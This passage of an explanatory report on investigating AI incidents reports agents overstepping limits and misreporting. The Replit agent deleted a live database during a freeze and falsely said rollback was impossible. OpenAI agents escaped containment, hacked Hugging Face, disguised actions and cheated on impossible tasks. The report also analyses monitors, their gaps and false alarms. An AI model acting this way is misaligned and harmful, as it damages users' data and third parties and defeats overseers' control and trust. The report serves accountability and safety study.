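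Suppliers may have little to offer in return. Sidhu and colleagues checked the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies for "downstream attribution" and found it only in Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, though companies may do more than they publish. NVIDIA's version is a watermark that identifies output as AI-generated, which wouldn't help a deployer learn why an answer was wrong.

### Detecting a change from outside

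A deployer can at least test whether the service has changed. Some suppliers return, along with the answer, the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular supplier's service. The probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24 readings and flagged only unusually large jumps.

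In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked some of the suppliers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A deployer could therefore have good evidence of a change and no way to learn what it was. The test can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it works only where the supplier returns probabilities. On one large gateway, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints did so.

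*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the model's top choices for the first token are almost tied. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce two different replies starts producing only one. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A supplier's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the supplier had redirected requests for one model to a different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

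*You've Changed* (2025) describes a similar test and suggests using it to decide where to focus debugging. These tests can support little more than that, because a change whose date matches the errors may be unrelated to them, and a test of the first token can miss a filter that affects only certain topics.

### A refund assistant with two updates

In this invented example, a shop uses an AI assistant to answer questions about refunds. The assistant finds passages in an index of the shop's policies, and a supplier's model uses them to write an answer. In the same week, the supplier updates the model and the shop rebuilds its index. Customers start getting wrong advice.

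The shop still has the old index, and the supplier still offers the old model. The shop picks 1,000 saved conversations at random and has the assistant answer them again under all four combinations. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| New model | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The new model alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate of wrong answers, and the new index alone adds 0.1. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 1.3 per cent. It is 4.5 per cent, so 32 of the 35 extra wrong answers come from the combination, an effect statisticians call an interaction. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though it could easily explain the two small differences.

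An investigator looking for one root cause would probably blame whichever change came last. If the supplier updated the model first, the error rate rose from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, then to 4.5 per cent when the shop updated the index, so the index seems to be the cause. If the shop updated first, the rate rose from 1.0 to 1.1 and then to 4.5 per cent, so the model seems to be the cause. But reversing either change would bring the rate back to about 1 per cent. Averaging over the two orders would assign 1.8 percentage points of the rise to the model and 1.7 to the index. A contract could use that formula to divide the costs, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide what to repair.

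For that, the shop has to read the 45 wrong answers. Suppose most of them concern sale items. The new index cuts documents into shorter passages, which often separates the refund rule from the words "except items bought on sale". The old model usually searched again when a passage looked incomplete, while the new one answers straight away. The shop can test this explanation by restoring the missing words to the passages and running the failed conversations again. It can also try telling the new model to search twice. If both changes work, the shop can use either one and keep both the new index and the new model.

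The shop must simulate the refund tool during the test, or the reruns will pay out real money. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which combination produced them. Each rerun should start from a recorded point in the conversation and produce only the next reply, because the customer's later messages were reactions to the original answers. The shop also has to keep its prompt and settings the same, and ask the supplier whether filters or servers differ between the two models.

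The test also depends on both parties keeping their old versions. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the shop can measure only the bottom row, where the error rate rises from 1.2 to 4.5 per cent and the index seems to be the cause. If the shop has overwritten its old index, it can measure only the right-hand column, and the model seems to be the cause. Either party can therefore shift suspicion to the other by discarding its own old version, even innocently.

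Three simultaneous changes would require eight combinations, and ten would require 1,024. It is much cheaper to avoid making changes at the same time.

### Incidents in Microsoft's cloud services

Deployers rarely see how often faults arise in a supplier's own systems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, had access to Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They used hundreds of thousands of incidents for general statistics and classified the causes of a smaller set of severe ones by hand. Microsoft's policy kept the exact numbers out of the paper. The causes of the severe incidents were:

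- infrastructure, such as worn-out chips: 27.2 per cent
- configuration: 24.5 per cent
- bugs in code: 21.5 per cent
- incorrect use by customers: 14.1 per cent
- mistakes in operation, such as using expired credentials: 12.7 per cent

Slow or failing services and failed deployments were the main symptoms in most cases. Invalid output, including faulty content filtering, was the main symptom in 14.5 per cent. The model may be sound even when its output is invalid, because a faulty chip can make it produce gibberish.

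As noted earlier, this study found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's other cloud services. Those people included engineers as well as customers. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immature monitoring, since nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Users often had to report invalid output themselves, so a deployer that passes on clear examples of bad answers may be giving the supplier its first warning.

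It should save those examples quickly, because the fault may be gone by the time the deployer tries to reproduce it. About 20 per cent of the severe incidents ended without intervention, and engineers ended another 15 per cent by rolling back a change.

A deployer can't take these figures as the odds for its own incident. An incident caused by a customer's outdated policy document might never enter Microsoft's database, and practices at Microsoft and elsewhere may have changed since early 2024. The researchers also assigned each incident a single cause, choosing the most prominent if several applied, so they would have put the refund assistant's incident in one of the five categories without recording the interaction between its causes. The 14.1 per cent for customer error calls for particular caution because it comes from the supplier's own records.

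### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a freeze meant to prevent changes. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback worked.

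Headlines said that the AI had gone rogue, but the case involves three separate matters.

The first is the model's behaviour. The agent ran a destructive command despite instructions to wait for approval, then made a false claim about recovery. Lemkin could document both, but he couldn't see how training had contributed. Tom's Hardware reports that when he asked the agent, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". As with Anthropic's models, the agent's explanation of itself is at best a hypothesis to test.

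The damage also depended on what the agent had permission to do. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". The freeze seems to have been an instruction that the agent could disregard, with no technical block to enforce it. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. With that separation, the same behaviour would have damaged only a development copy.

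Recovery arrangements determined how much harm the deletion did. Replit had backups, and Masad described restoring a project as a single click, but Lemkin learned about his options from the agent, which was a weak point. It isn't strange to ask a product's own assistant how the product works, though The Stack faults him for believing the agent, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged it. A list of backups directly from Replit's systems would have let him check what the agent told him.

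An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes "permanent data loss", which contradicts Lemkin's own account. Anyone relying on that entry would overstate the harm and miss the one safeguard that worked.

Masad promised a postmortem, NDTV reported. At the time, he announced changes that mostly concern permissions and recovery, along with a mode in which users can plan with the agent without putting their code at risk. These measures are sensible, but they don't show how often the agent would ignore an instruction to stop.

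### What to arrange beforehand

After an incident, a supplier may have little reason to volunteer information, so a deployer should agree on the following before signing the contract.

A deployer that pins a model version can decide when to move to a new one. The contract should require the provider to keep the old version available for an overlap period long enough to run the four-combination test. Changes to the systems that serve a model can still affect a pinned version. The faults that degraded Claude in August 2025 were in those systems, so a customer who had pinned a version could still have received bad answers.

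The deployer and the supplier both need to keep logs for an agreed period and stop deleting them when either asks. Anthropic explained those faults 43 days after the first one began, so under a 30-day retention rule, records of the earliest errors would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. The deployer should store the supplier's identifier for each request so that the two sets of logs can be matched.

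The supplier's change notices should cover safety filters, server software and default settings as well as new models. The deployer should keep a dated list of its own changes to compare with the supplier's.

To be enforceable, a duty to cooperate must specify a named contact, a deadline for answers, a list of records, and a right to rerun requests on the version involved. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access, either on site or through a special connection. A small deployer probably can't negotiate such access, but it can favour suppliers that publish changelogs and offer pinned versions, and it can run its own change tests.

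A joint investigation plan should specify who can pause the service, who preserves which evidence, who informs customers and who keeps the shared timeline. The plan doesn't replace any statutory duty to report. The parties can test whether they could gather the evidence during an incident by trying to assemble the full record of a harmless request from last month.

### When each side blames the other

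A supplier that blames the deployer may avoid paying compensation, changing a model that many customers use, and answering their questions. A deployer that blames the supplier may get compensation and avoid changing its own procedures. Each can support its position with true statements. In the refund example, the supplier can say that its new model works well with the old index, and the shop can say that its new index works well with the old model.

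The most useful evidence is often the exact request that produced the bad answer. The parties can resend it directly to the supplier's service, without the deployer's software. If the request contained the complete refund policy and the model still gets it wrong, a failed search can't explain the error. If part of the policy was missing, the shop has something to fix, although a better model might have said that it lacked the information.

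The supplier's log for that request can show which version, filters and servers handled it. Complaints from other customers also help, because if unrelated businesses began seeing the same fault in the same hour, one shop's index is unlikely to be the cause. The supplier's duty to cooperate should therefore include sharing those complaints, with the other customers' names removed.

Before running any test, the two sides should agree on the conversations, the scoring rules and what each result would mean. Otherwise, whichever side the result goes against can object to the method afterwards. If they don't trust each other, an outside investigator can hold a copy of the index and run both models.

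For the refund assistant, this evidence would show that the rise in errors required both changes. Who should pay would still depend on the contract and the law. To prevent a repeat, the parties need to ask who could have tested the new model with the new index before customers used them together. Only the shop had the index, so only the shop could have run that test, and only if the supplier had told it about the update in time.

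## Turning findings into changes and checking that they work

The shop and its supplier now know that two updates together caused the wrong refund advice, but they still have to choose a remedy. The shop could ask staff to watch for bad answers, or run a set of test questions before each release. It could also have its software block any new index that hasn't passed those tests with the current model. These remedies are unlikely to work equally well.

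### Why some actions are stronger than others

The most detailed guidance on this choice comes from health care. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide *RCA2*, short for "root cause analyses and actions", calls choosing and carrying out the actions the most important step.

Writing a finding as a sentence that links a condition to the harm helps turn it into an action. The café's finding might be "Nobody had the job of checking labels when a recipe changed, so a wrong label stayed in use and a customer ate almonds." The owner could then remove the condition by selling only nut-free cakes, or block its effect by design, for example by having the baker's software print each label from the recipe. She could also add labels to the delivery checklist to catch the problem in time. If none of these is possible, she could prepare people better, for example by reminding the assistant to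 ask the kitchen.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, adapted an idea from worker safety in 2001 to create an "action hierarchy" that ranks actions in roughly this way. The AI examples below are not part of the original.

| Strength | Hospital examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct connector, simpler processes, standard equipment | An agent with no network connection, a tool that cannot delete live data |
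| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff, two nurses who calculate a dose independently | A monitor that pages staff, a checklist for restarting a test |
| Weaker | Warning labels, audible alarms, new policies, training, one nurse who checks another's calculation | A rule that staff must report odd behaviour, a reminder to read alerts |

The stronger actions depend less on people remembering to do the right thing. The two entries about nurses also reflect the problem of shared failures, because a nurse who reads a colleague's calculation may follow the same faulty reasoning.

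IHI asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action from each review. The Minnesota Department of Health asks for at least one per cause, which is a better rule because under IHI's, a team could fix one cause thoroughly and address the rest only with reminders. Both accept weaker actions as temporary measures.

### What one hospital recommended

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 root cause analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State carried out from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed a solution. The most common solutions were training (20 per cent), changes to a process (19.6 per cent) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2 per cent). These shares are approximate, because the paper reports 731 solutions in its abstract and 499 in its main text.

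After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, investigators concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective as written, blamed human error, and proposed reminding staff of the policy at meetings. Surgical teams kept leaving objects inside patients, although the hospital analysed every case.

Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repeats to the quality and type of the solutions. That is plausible, but the records don't show whether the hospital carried out its solutions, and there was no comparison hospital. A hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year would probably have some repeats even with good solutions.

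There is also little evidence for the hierarchy itself. Kellogg and colleagues found no trials of root-cause analysis or the solutions it produces. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, graded the strength of recommendations but did not measure their outcomes. The hierarchy is based mainly on long experience in engineering and the sensible idea that people forget things.

### Grading OpenAI's plan

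OpenAI's August technical report sets out the company's response to the Hugging Face break-in, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises it. The plan covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI doesn't grade its actions, and applying a hospital scale to them takes some judgement.

| Cause | Representative action | Part of the plan | Strength |
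|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet through a shared package server | Remove the server from the environment, and isolate risky runs behind two independent layers of network controls | Security | Stronger |
| OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests | Monitor training and tests that use tools, and page staff about severe cases | Monitoring | Intermediate |
| Training sometimes rewarded cheating and probing | Reward agents for stopping safely or reporting a broken task | Alignment | Unknown until tested |
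| Agents adopted goals from other agents | Train models to distrust unauthorised instructions | Alignment | Unknown until tested |
| Early warnings did not lead staff to stop the tests | Define what staff must escalate and who may stop or restart a run | Incident response | Weaker |
| A stop depended on staff acting on an alert | End a test automatically if nobody answers the page | Monitoring | Stronger, once it works |

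Alignment actions are hard to rank on this scale. Training for hospital staff ranks low partly because people forget what they learned or leave their jobs. A model's training affects every copy of the model, so the same rank would be too low. But training a model only makes a behaviour more or less likely, and its rank depends on how much the behaviour changes in tests.

OpenAI has paired its new escalation rule, which would be weak by itself, with a useful default. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued while its containment was in doubt, which would be a reason to stop under the new rule.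 In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a pause within an hour could have prevented much of the harm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

Several causes have no clear matching action:

- **Impossible tasks.** OpenAI will reward agents that stop when a task is impossible, but the plan includes no step for finding and removing such tasks.
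- **Long reasoning.** Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The plan sets no limit on this and requires no extra protection for it.
- **The restart.** The plan will clarify who may approve a restart, but not what evidence that person needs.
- **The missed warnings.** OpenAI is still reviewing why the organisation did not act on the signs in May and June.

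The plan also has few named owners, deadlines or measures of success. IHI treats these omissions as signs that a review is failing. OpenAI may have these details in an internal version, but readers of the public plan can't tell whether an action is late.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, because the agents were often explicit in their written reasoning. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at detecting these behaviours, so testing it on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a new one.

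The claim also leaves out false alarms. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 contains a real escape, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of escapes but also flags 1 per cent of harmless runs. Staff would get about 105 false alarms for each escape caught, and might soon start dismissing alerts from hacking tests.

And a page doesn't stop a run. OpenAI's staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests still went on or resumed. To support the full claim, OpenAI would need to:

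1. Fix the version of the monitor, then test it on escapes that nobody used to improve it.
2. Run it on the July transcripts in their original order, and record when it would have sent the first page and what the page would have said.
3. Count its false alarms on a large sample of ordinary hacking tests.
4. Mix real and harmless alerts, send them to on-call staff who don't know which are which, and record whether they stop the right runs.
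5. Repeat the tests with agents that don't write down what they intend to do.

The last test matters because researchers have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its aims, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

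Outside testers can also find gaps that the developer missed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings in October.

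### Following up

IHI recommends assigning each action to one person with the authority and resources to carry it out, because committee members can each assume that someone else is responsible. Each action also needs a deadline and at least one measure. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* distinguishes process measures, which confirm that somebody made the change, from outcome measures, which show whether the change worked. The team should choose the measures and the passing score beforehand so that it isn't tempted to report whichever number improved.

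Here is how a developer might follow up one invented action, an automatic stop for any run that reaches the live internet:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of research infrastructure |
| Deadline | 30 days after approval |
| Process measure | Every run that uses tools has the automatic stop |
| Outcome measure | The run stops within five minutes in all of 60 unannounced drills |
| Original conditions | A persistent model gets impossible tasks and plenty of time to reason, in a sealed copy of the environment |
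| Displaced risk | Staff exempt inconvenient runs, or agents find a route that doesn't trigger the stop |

If all 60 drills succeed, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the stop fails less than 5 per cent of the time in drills like these (0.95^60 is about 0.046).

The test under the original conditions should use a model at least as capable as the one in the incident. Investigators can then remove one fix at a time to see which ones prevent the behaviour. If the agents never misbehave with every fix removed, the test has failed to reproduce the incident, and a good result with the fixes in place is little evidence that they work.

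Displaced risk is harm that moves elsewhere after a fix. When OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet, it tested them by having AI agents attack them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents still found ways to break out of their virtual machines and pass messages to one another. Offline training may also postpone some problems, because a model might first encounter the live internet when employees or customers use it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain broader access.

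ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting, followed by audits to confirm that staff have kept up the changes for 12 to 18 months. An AI developer may train several new models in that time, so it should also repeat the tests on each one.

### The September 2026 incident

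On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run had to identify the writer of a blog post from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that when the agent's searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Monitoring flagged the incident in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic stop then failed, which left staff confused about whether the run should have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

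The incident has different implications for each part of the plan, so it doesn't show that the fixes after July failed as a whole.

**Containment.** The agent used a different route that OpenAI had left open, so the incident is not evidence against removing the package server. After July, OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its test agents later found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

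The monitor's alert is better evidence than the claim about July, because OpenAI could not have tuned the monitor on an event that hadn't happened yet. But one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, since nobody can count the escapes that a monitor missed.

Staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, but the run continued for about five times that long. A drill might have revealed both the broken stop and the confusion.

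The agent again responded to a frustrating task by going outside its limits. OpenAI says its training already penalised this behaviour correctly, so a penalty was not enough to prevent it in this model. One incident can't show whether the new alignment training has made the behaviour rarer.

The harm was much smaller than in July, but the fixes may not be the reason. This agent was doing a search task, while the July agents were taking a hacking test with safeguards switched off.

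A quiet period after a fix can also mislead. Suppose that escapes occur at random, on average once every ten weeks. Even if the fix does nothing, the chance of seeing none in the next ten weeks is 37 per cent (e^−1). The chance of seeing none in 30 weeks is about 5 per cent. A developer learns more by counting blocked and successful attempts per thousand runs, as long as its monitoring stays the same, because better monitoring can increase the number of recorded incidents even as the risk falls.

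OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, without live internet access. This is a stronger action than adding filters because it aims to remove the connection altogether. OpenAI also tested its defences before the restart, which it apparently hadn't done in July. Its account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says only that it found no easy way for agents to get online undetected by its monitors. There could still be routes that take more effort or that the monitors would detect.

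### A checklist for reading an incident report

Readers outside the company usually have to judge an investigation by its published report. These six questions apply to any such report, and OpenAI's August report serves as an example.

| Question | OpenAI's August report |
|---|---|
| **Window:** Does the account begin at the earliest known sign of trouble? | Yes. It begins in April, well before the break-in. |
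| **Evidence:** What records support each claim, has an outsider checked them, and has anyone redacted the report? | METR studied the agents' conduct, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. No outsider has published a check of staff decisions. |
| **Alternatives:** Did the investigators test other explanations? | In part. OpenAI tested the effect of different prompts and safeguards, but reports no retraining without the suspected causes. |
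| **Management:** Does the inquiry cover the people who set priorities and approved risks? | Barely. OpenAI is reviewing its processes separately. |
| **Unknowns:** Does the report list what the investigators could not establish? | In part. It calls some results preliminary, but has no list of open questions. |
| **Actions:** Does each cause have a suitable action, with an owner, a deadline and a measure? | Containment has strong actions. Impossible tasks have only a partial remedy, and few actions have owners or deadlines. |

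## How competitive pressure affects the findings

OpenAI's August report gives far more detail about how agents broke into Hugging Face than about the management decisions behind the incident. Competition may be one reason, since an investigation takes up engineers' time, delays other work and can reveal methods to rivals. But the lack of detail could also be because the inquiry was unfinished or lawyers objected, so an investigator who suspects competition needs evidence of how it changed the findings.

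### Four effects and how to detect them

Competition can leave investigators less time, narrow their scope, keep methods secret, or steer them towards causes that are cheap to fix.

| Effect | What would show that it operated | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | Findings change when investigators get more days, and staff messages tie the deadline to a launch | The company wanted to warn others quickly |
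| Narrower scope | A draft of the terms contains a relevant question that the company struck out for a commercial reason | The question would take months, or another team is studying it |
| Secrecy about methods | The full report supports a conclusion that readers can't draw from the published one, and the company cites rivals as the reason | The missing details would help attackers |
| Cheap causes | Equally good evidence supports a cheap cause and an expensive one, and managers drop the expensive one because of its cost | The expensive cause is harder to test |

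In each case, showing that competition affected the findings means establishing both that the limit changed them and that competition was the reason for the limit. Outsiders can sometimes establish the first, but the second usually takes drafts, messages or interviews, because several motives can lead to the same result. For example, OpenAI didn't explain what determined the launch date of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so outsiders can't tell whether a rival's plans influenced it.

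### The terms at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is a good place to look for these effects because the two groups published their terms. They spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July.

The shortage of time affected what METR found. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times story that The Indian Express reprinted. The researchers could read the logs only in those offices, and they stayed until ten each night. METR also reports that it couldn't repeat some experiments from its earlier visits on the full set of transcripts, so those results may omit relevant events.

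A cap on computing speed can have the same effect as a deadline. OpenAI at first let METR's AI readers process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the cap to 180 million and later to 400 million. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading each one twelve times would take more than 32 hours at 40 million tokens a minute and just over three hours at 400 million.

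This doesn't show that competition caused the shortage. OpenAI raised the cap at METR's request and twice invited the team back, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been stalling.

The scope is harder to judge. Six of the seven questions resemble ones that METR published the day before it signed the agreement. Besides the exclusions already mentioned, such as training, the terms left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, and whether the research model would have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's products, for instance by producing training data.

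The end date mattered too, because agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that this later episode was probably more important for understanding how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. The date makes sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Finding out whether OpenAI also had a commercial reason for choosing that attack as the subject would require the drafts of the terms and the messages about them.

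Secrecy is the only effect of competitive pressure for which the published record directly gives a commercial reason. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some numbers, part of one agent's name, and background on how it had trained and used the main model involved. Developers guard raw reasoning partly because a rival could learn from it or train a model on it.

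Competitive pressure probably had little effect on METR's conclusions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms, but METR kept a statement at the top of its report to disclose important redactions. METR states there that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where noted. This arrangement is useful because a company can withhold a fact without hiding that it has withheld something important. The noted gaps can still matter to readers with other questions, such as those who need the missing background on training to work out where the behaviour came from.

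There is only weak evidence of a preference for causes that are cheap to fix. OpenAI asked METR to add the seventh question, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It was a good question, and the answer was yes, because impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. A suspicious reader might still see the request as steering the investigation, since repairing a test costs much less than changing how a company trains its models. But OpenAI has also accepted some expensive remedies, such as its new monitoring.

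The limited testing of training is a better reason for concern. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the suspected causes, and METR's terms kept it from studying training at all. Training is therefore one of the least tested possible causes, though it might be the most expensive to fix. A preference for causes that are cheaper to fix could explain this gap, but so could the difficulty of the experiments.

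### How independent was it?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free computing credits for reading the transcripts, but these look more like access to a laboratory than a fee. A bigger concern is that METR needs companies to invite it back.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that its researchers knew a report could discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. OpenAI also gave comments that went beyond redaction, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

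METR doesn't say what the judgement calls were, so readers can't tell whether they concerned a few adjectives or the prominence of a major finding. METR could reduce this doubt by giving its private report to a trusted third party, who could compare it with the published version and say publicly whether the two give the same impression.

Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms wasn't really independent. OpenAI set the dates, selected the records and could delete text. Shlegeris said the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that outside reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property, so AI companies could allow such access too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, objected that a corner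 shop has to meet more safety requirements to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents.

METR replies that early access produced findings that no outsider could otherwise have made. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, and it switched off the safeguards that had at first hindered METR's analysis. METR learned, for example, that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one action that an agent had deliberately disguised. Anyone relying on the transcripts needs to know this, and it would be very hard to discover from Hugging Face's side. OpenAI told The New York Times that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the lessons to better support future inquiries.

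Both sides are partly right, because independence has several parts. METR reached its own conclusions, and Shlegeris's public criticism suggests that taking part didn't silence Redwood. But OpenAI controlled which period and evidence METR could examine and, to a large extent, what it could publish. Khlaaf's comparison is strongest on access to training and the excluded weeks, and weaker on the transcripts, which METR could read in full but quote only sparingly.

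None of this helps when a company doesn't invite outside investigators. A developer that expects embarrassing findings has the most reason to keep outsiders away, so the published investigations may give too favourable a picture of the industry. METR's caution about discouraging companies from taking part is a reasonable response to that problem, but it can also lead to softer published reports, because companies are free to refuse.

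### What Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to broader access for the four Claude incidents than METR had at OpenAI. The access covered eight weeks instead of six days and included transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so researchers could notice a gap in the records, ask for more and repeat their experiments without needing a new invitation.

Competition may still limit what METR can publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Figures on research speed would interest a rival, so these redactions don't show that Anthropic would hide the causes of an incident. As with OpenAI, readers can check whether METR thinks the missing material affects its conclusions.

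The agreement is also voluntary. Anthropic deserves credit for accepting wider terms, but another developer can offer narrower ones or none. Johnson (2026) notes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the companies control the scope, terms and time frames of such work. One remedy is to give a public body the power to compel evidence.

### What a public board found about Uber

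The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has already investigated a death involving an automated system. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A person sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The board published its final report in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also made the system wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car maker's emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving.

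The operator was watching her phone, and the board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also examined why Uber had relied so heavily on her attention. Uber had recently removed the second employee from its test cars. It had cameras that recorded its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It also had no adequate way to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The board attributed these weaknesses to a poor safety culture at the company.

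The board also examined the regulators. Arizona had allowed testing without requiring companies to show how they would manage the risks. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but didn't require them or evaluate those it received. The board recommended that the agency require and evaluate these assessments, and that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a safety plan before testing.

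The NTSB can issue subpoenas and decides for itself how far up an organisation to look, so Uber couldn't limit the inquiry to the software or the night of the crash. METR's terms prevented it from investigating OpenAI this way. The NTSB also had no product to sell and wouldn't have to pay for the remedies.

The case is limited evidence for an AI board because it is a single investigation by an agency with decades of experience, and the agency could only recommend that regulators make changes. By naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause, the agency also gave the most prominence to the person with the least control over the system, and it listed the company's decisions only as contributing factors.

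### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which dates from 2022 according to Cybersecurity Dive, brought officials together with private experts inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Gizmodo lists its earlier subjects as the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and a 2023 break-in to Microsoft Exchange mailboxes.

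In its 2024 report on the Microsoft case, the board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board had no subpoena power and relied on voluntary cooperation, which suggests that investigators can criticize a company's management without the power to compel evidence. But Microsoft is a major supplier to the government and would have found it awkward to refuse. A company without that relationship might have felt freer to do so.

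DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed writing the board into law. Witnesses disagreed about subpoena power at a January 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that the board needed this power for complex incidents where companies had profits to protect.

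The board never got that power. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting head of DHS ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in a memo that cited a commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reports that this removed the board's non-government members in the middle of an investigation. They had been studying a Chinese group's intrusions into nine American telecoms companies.

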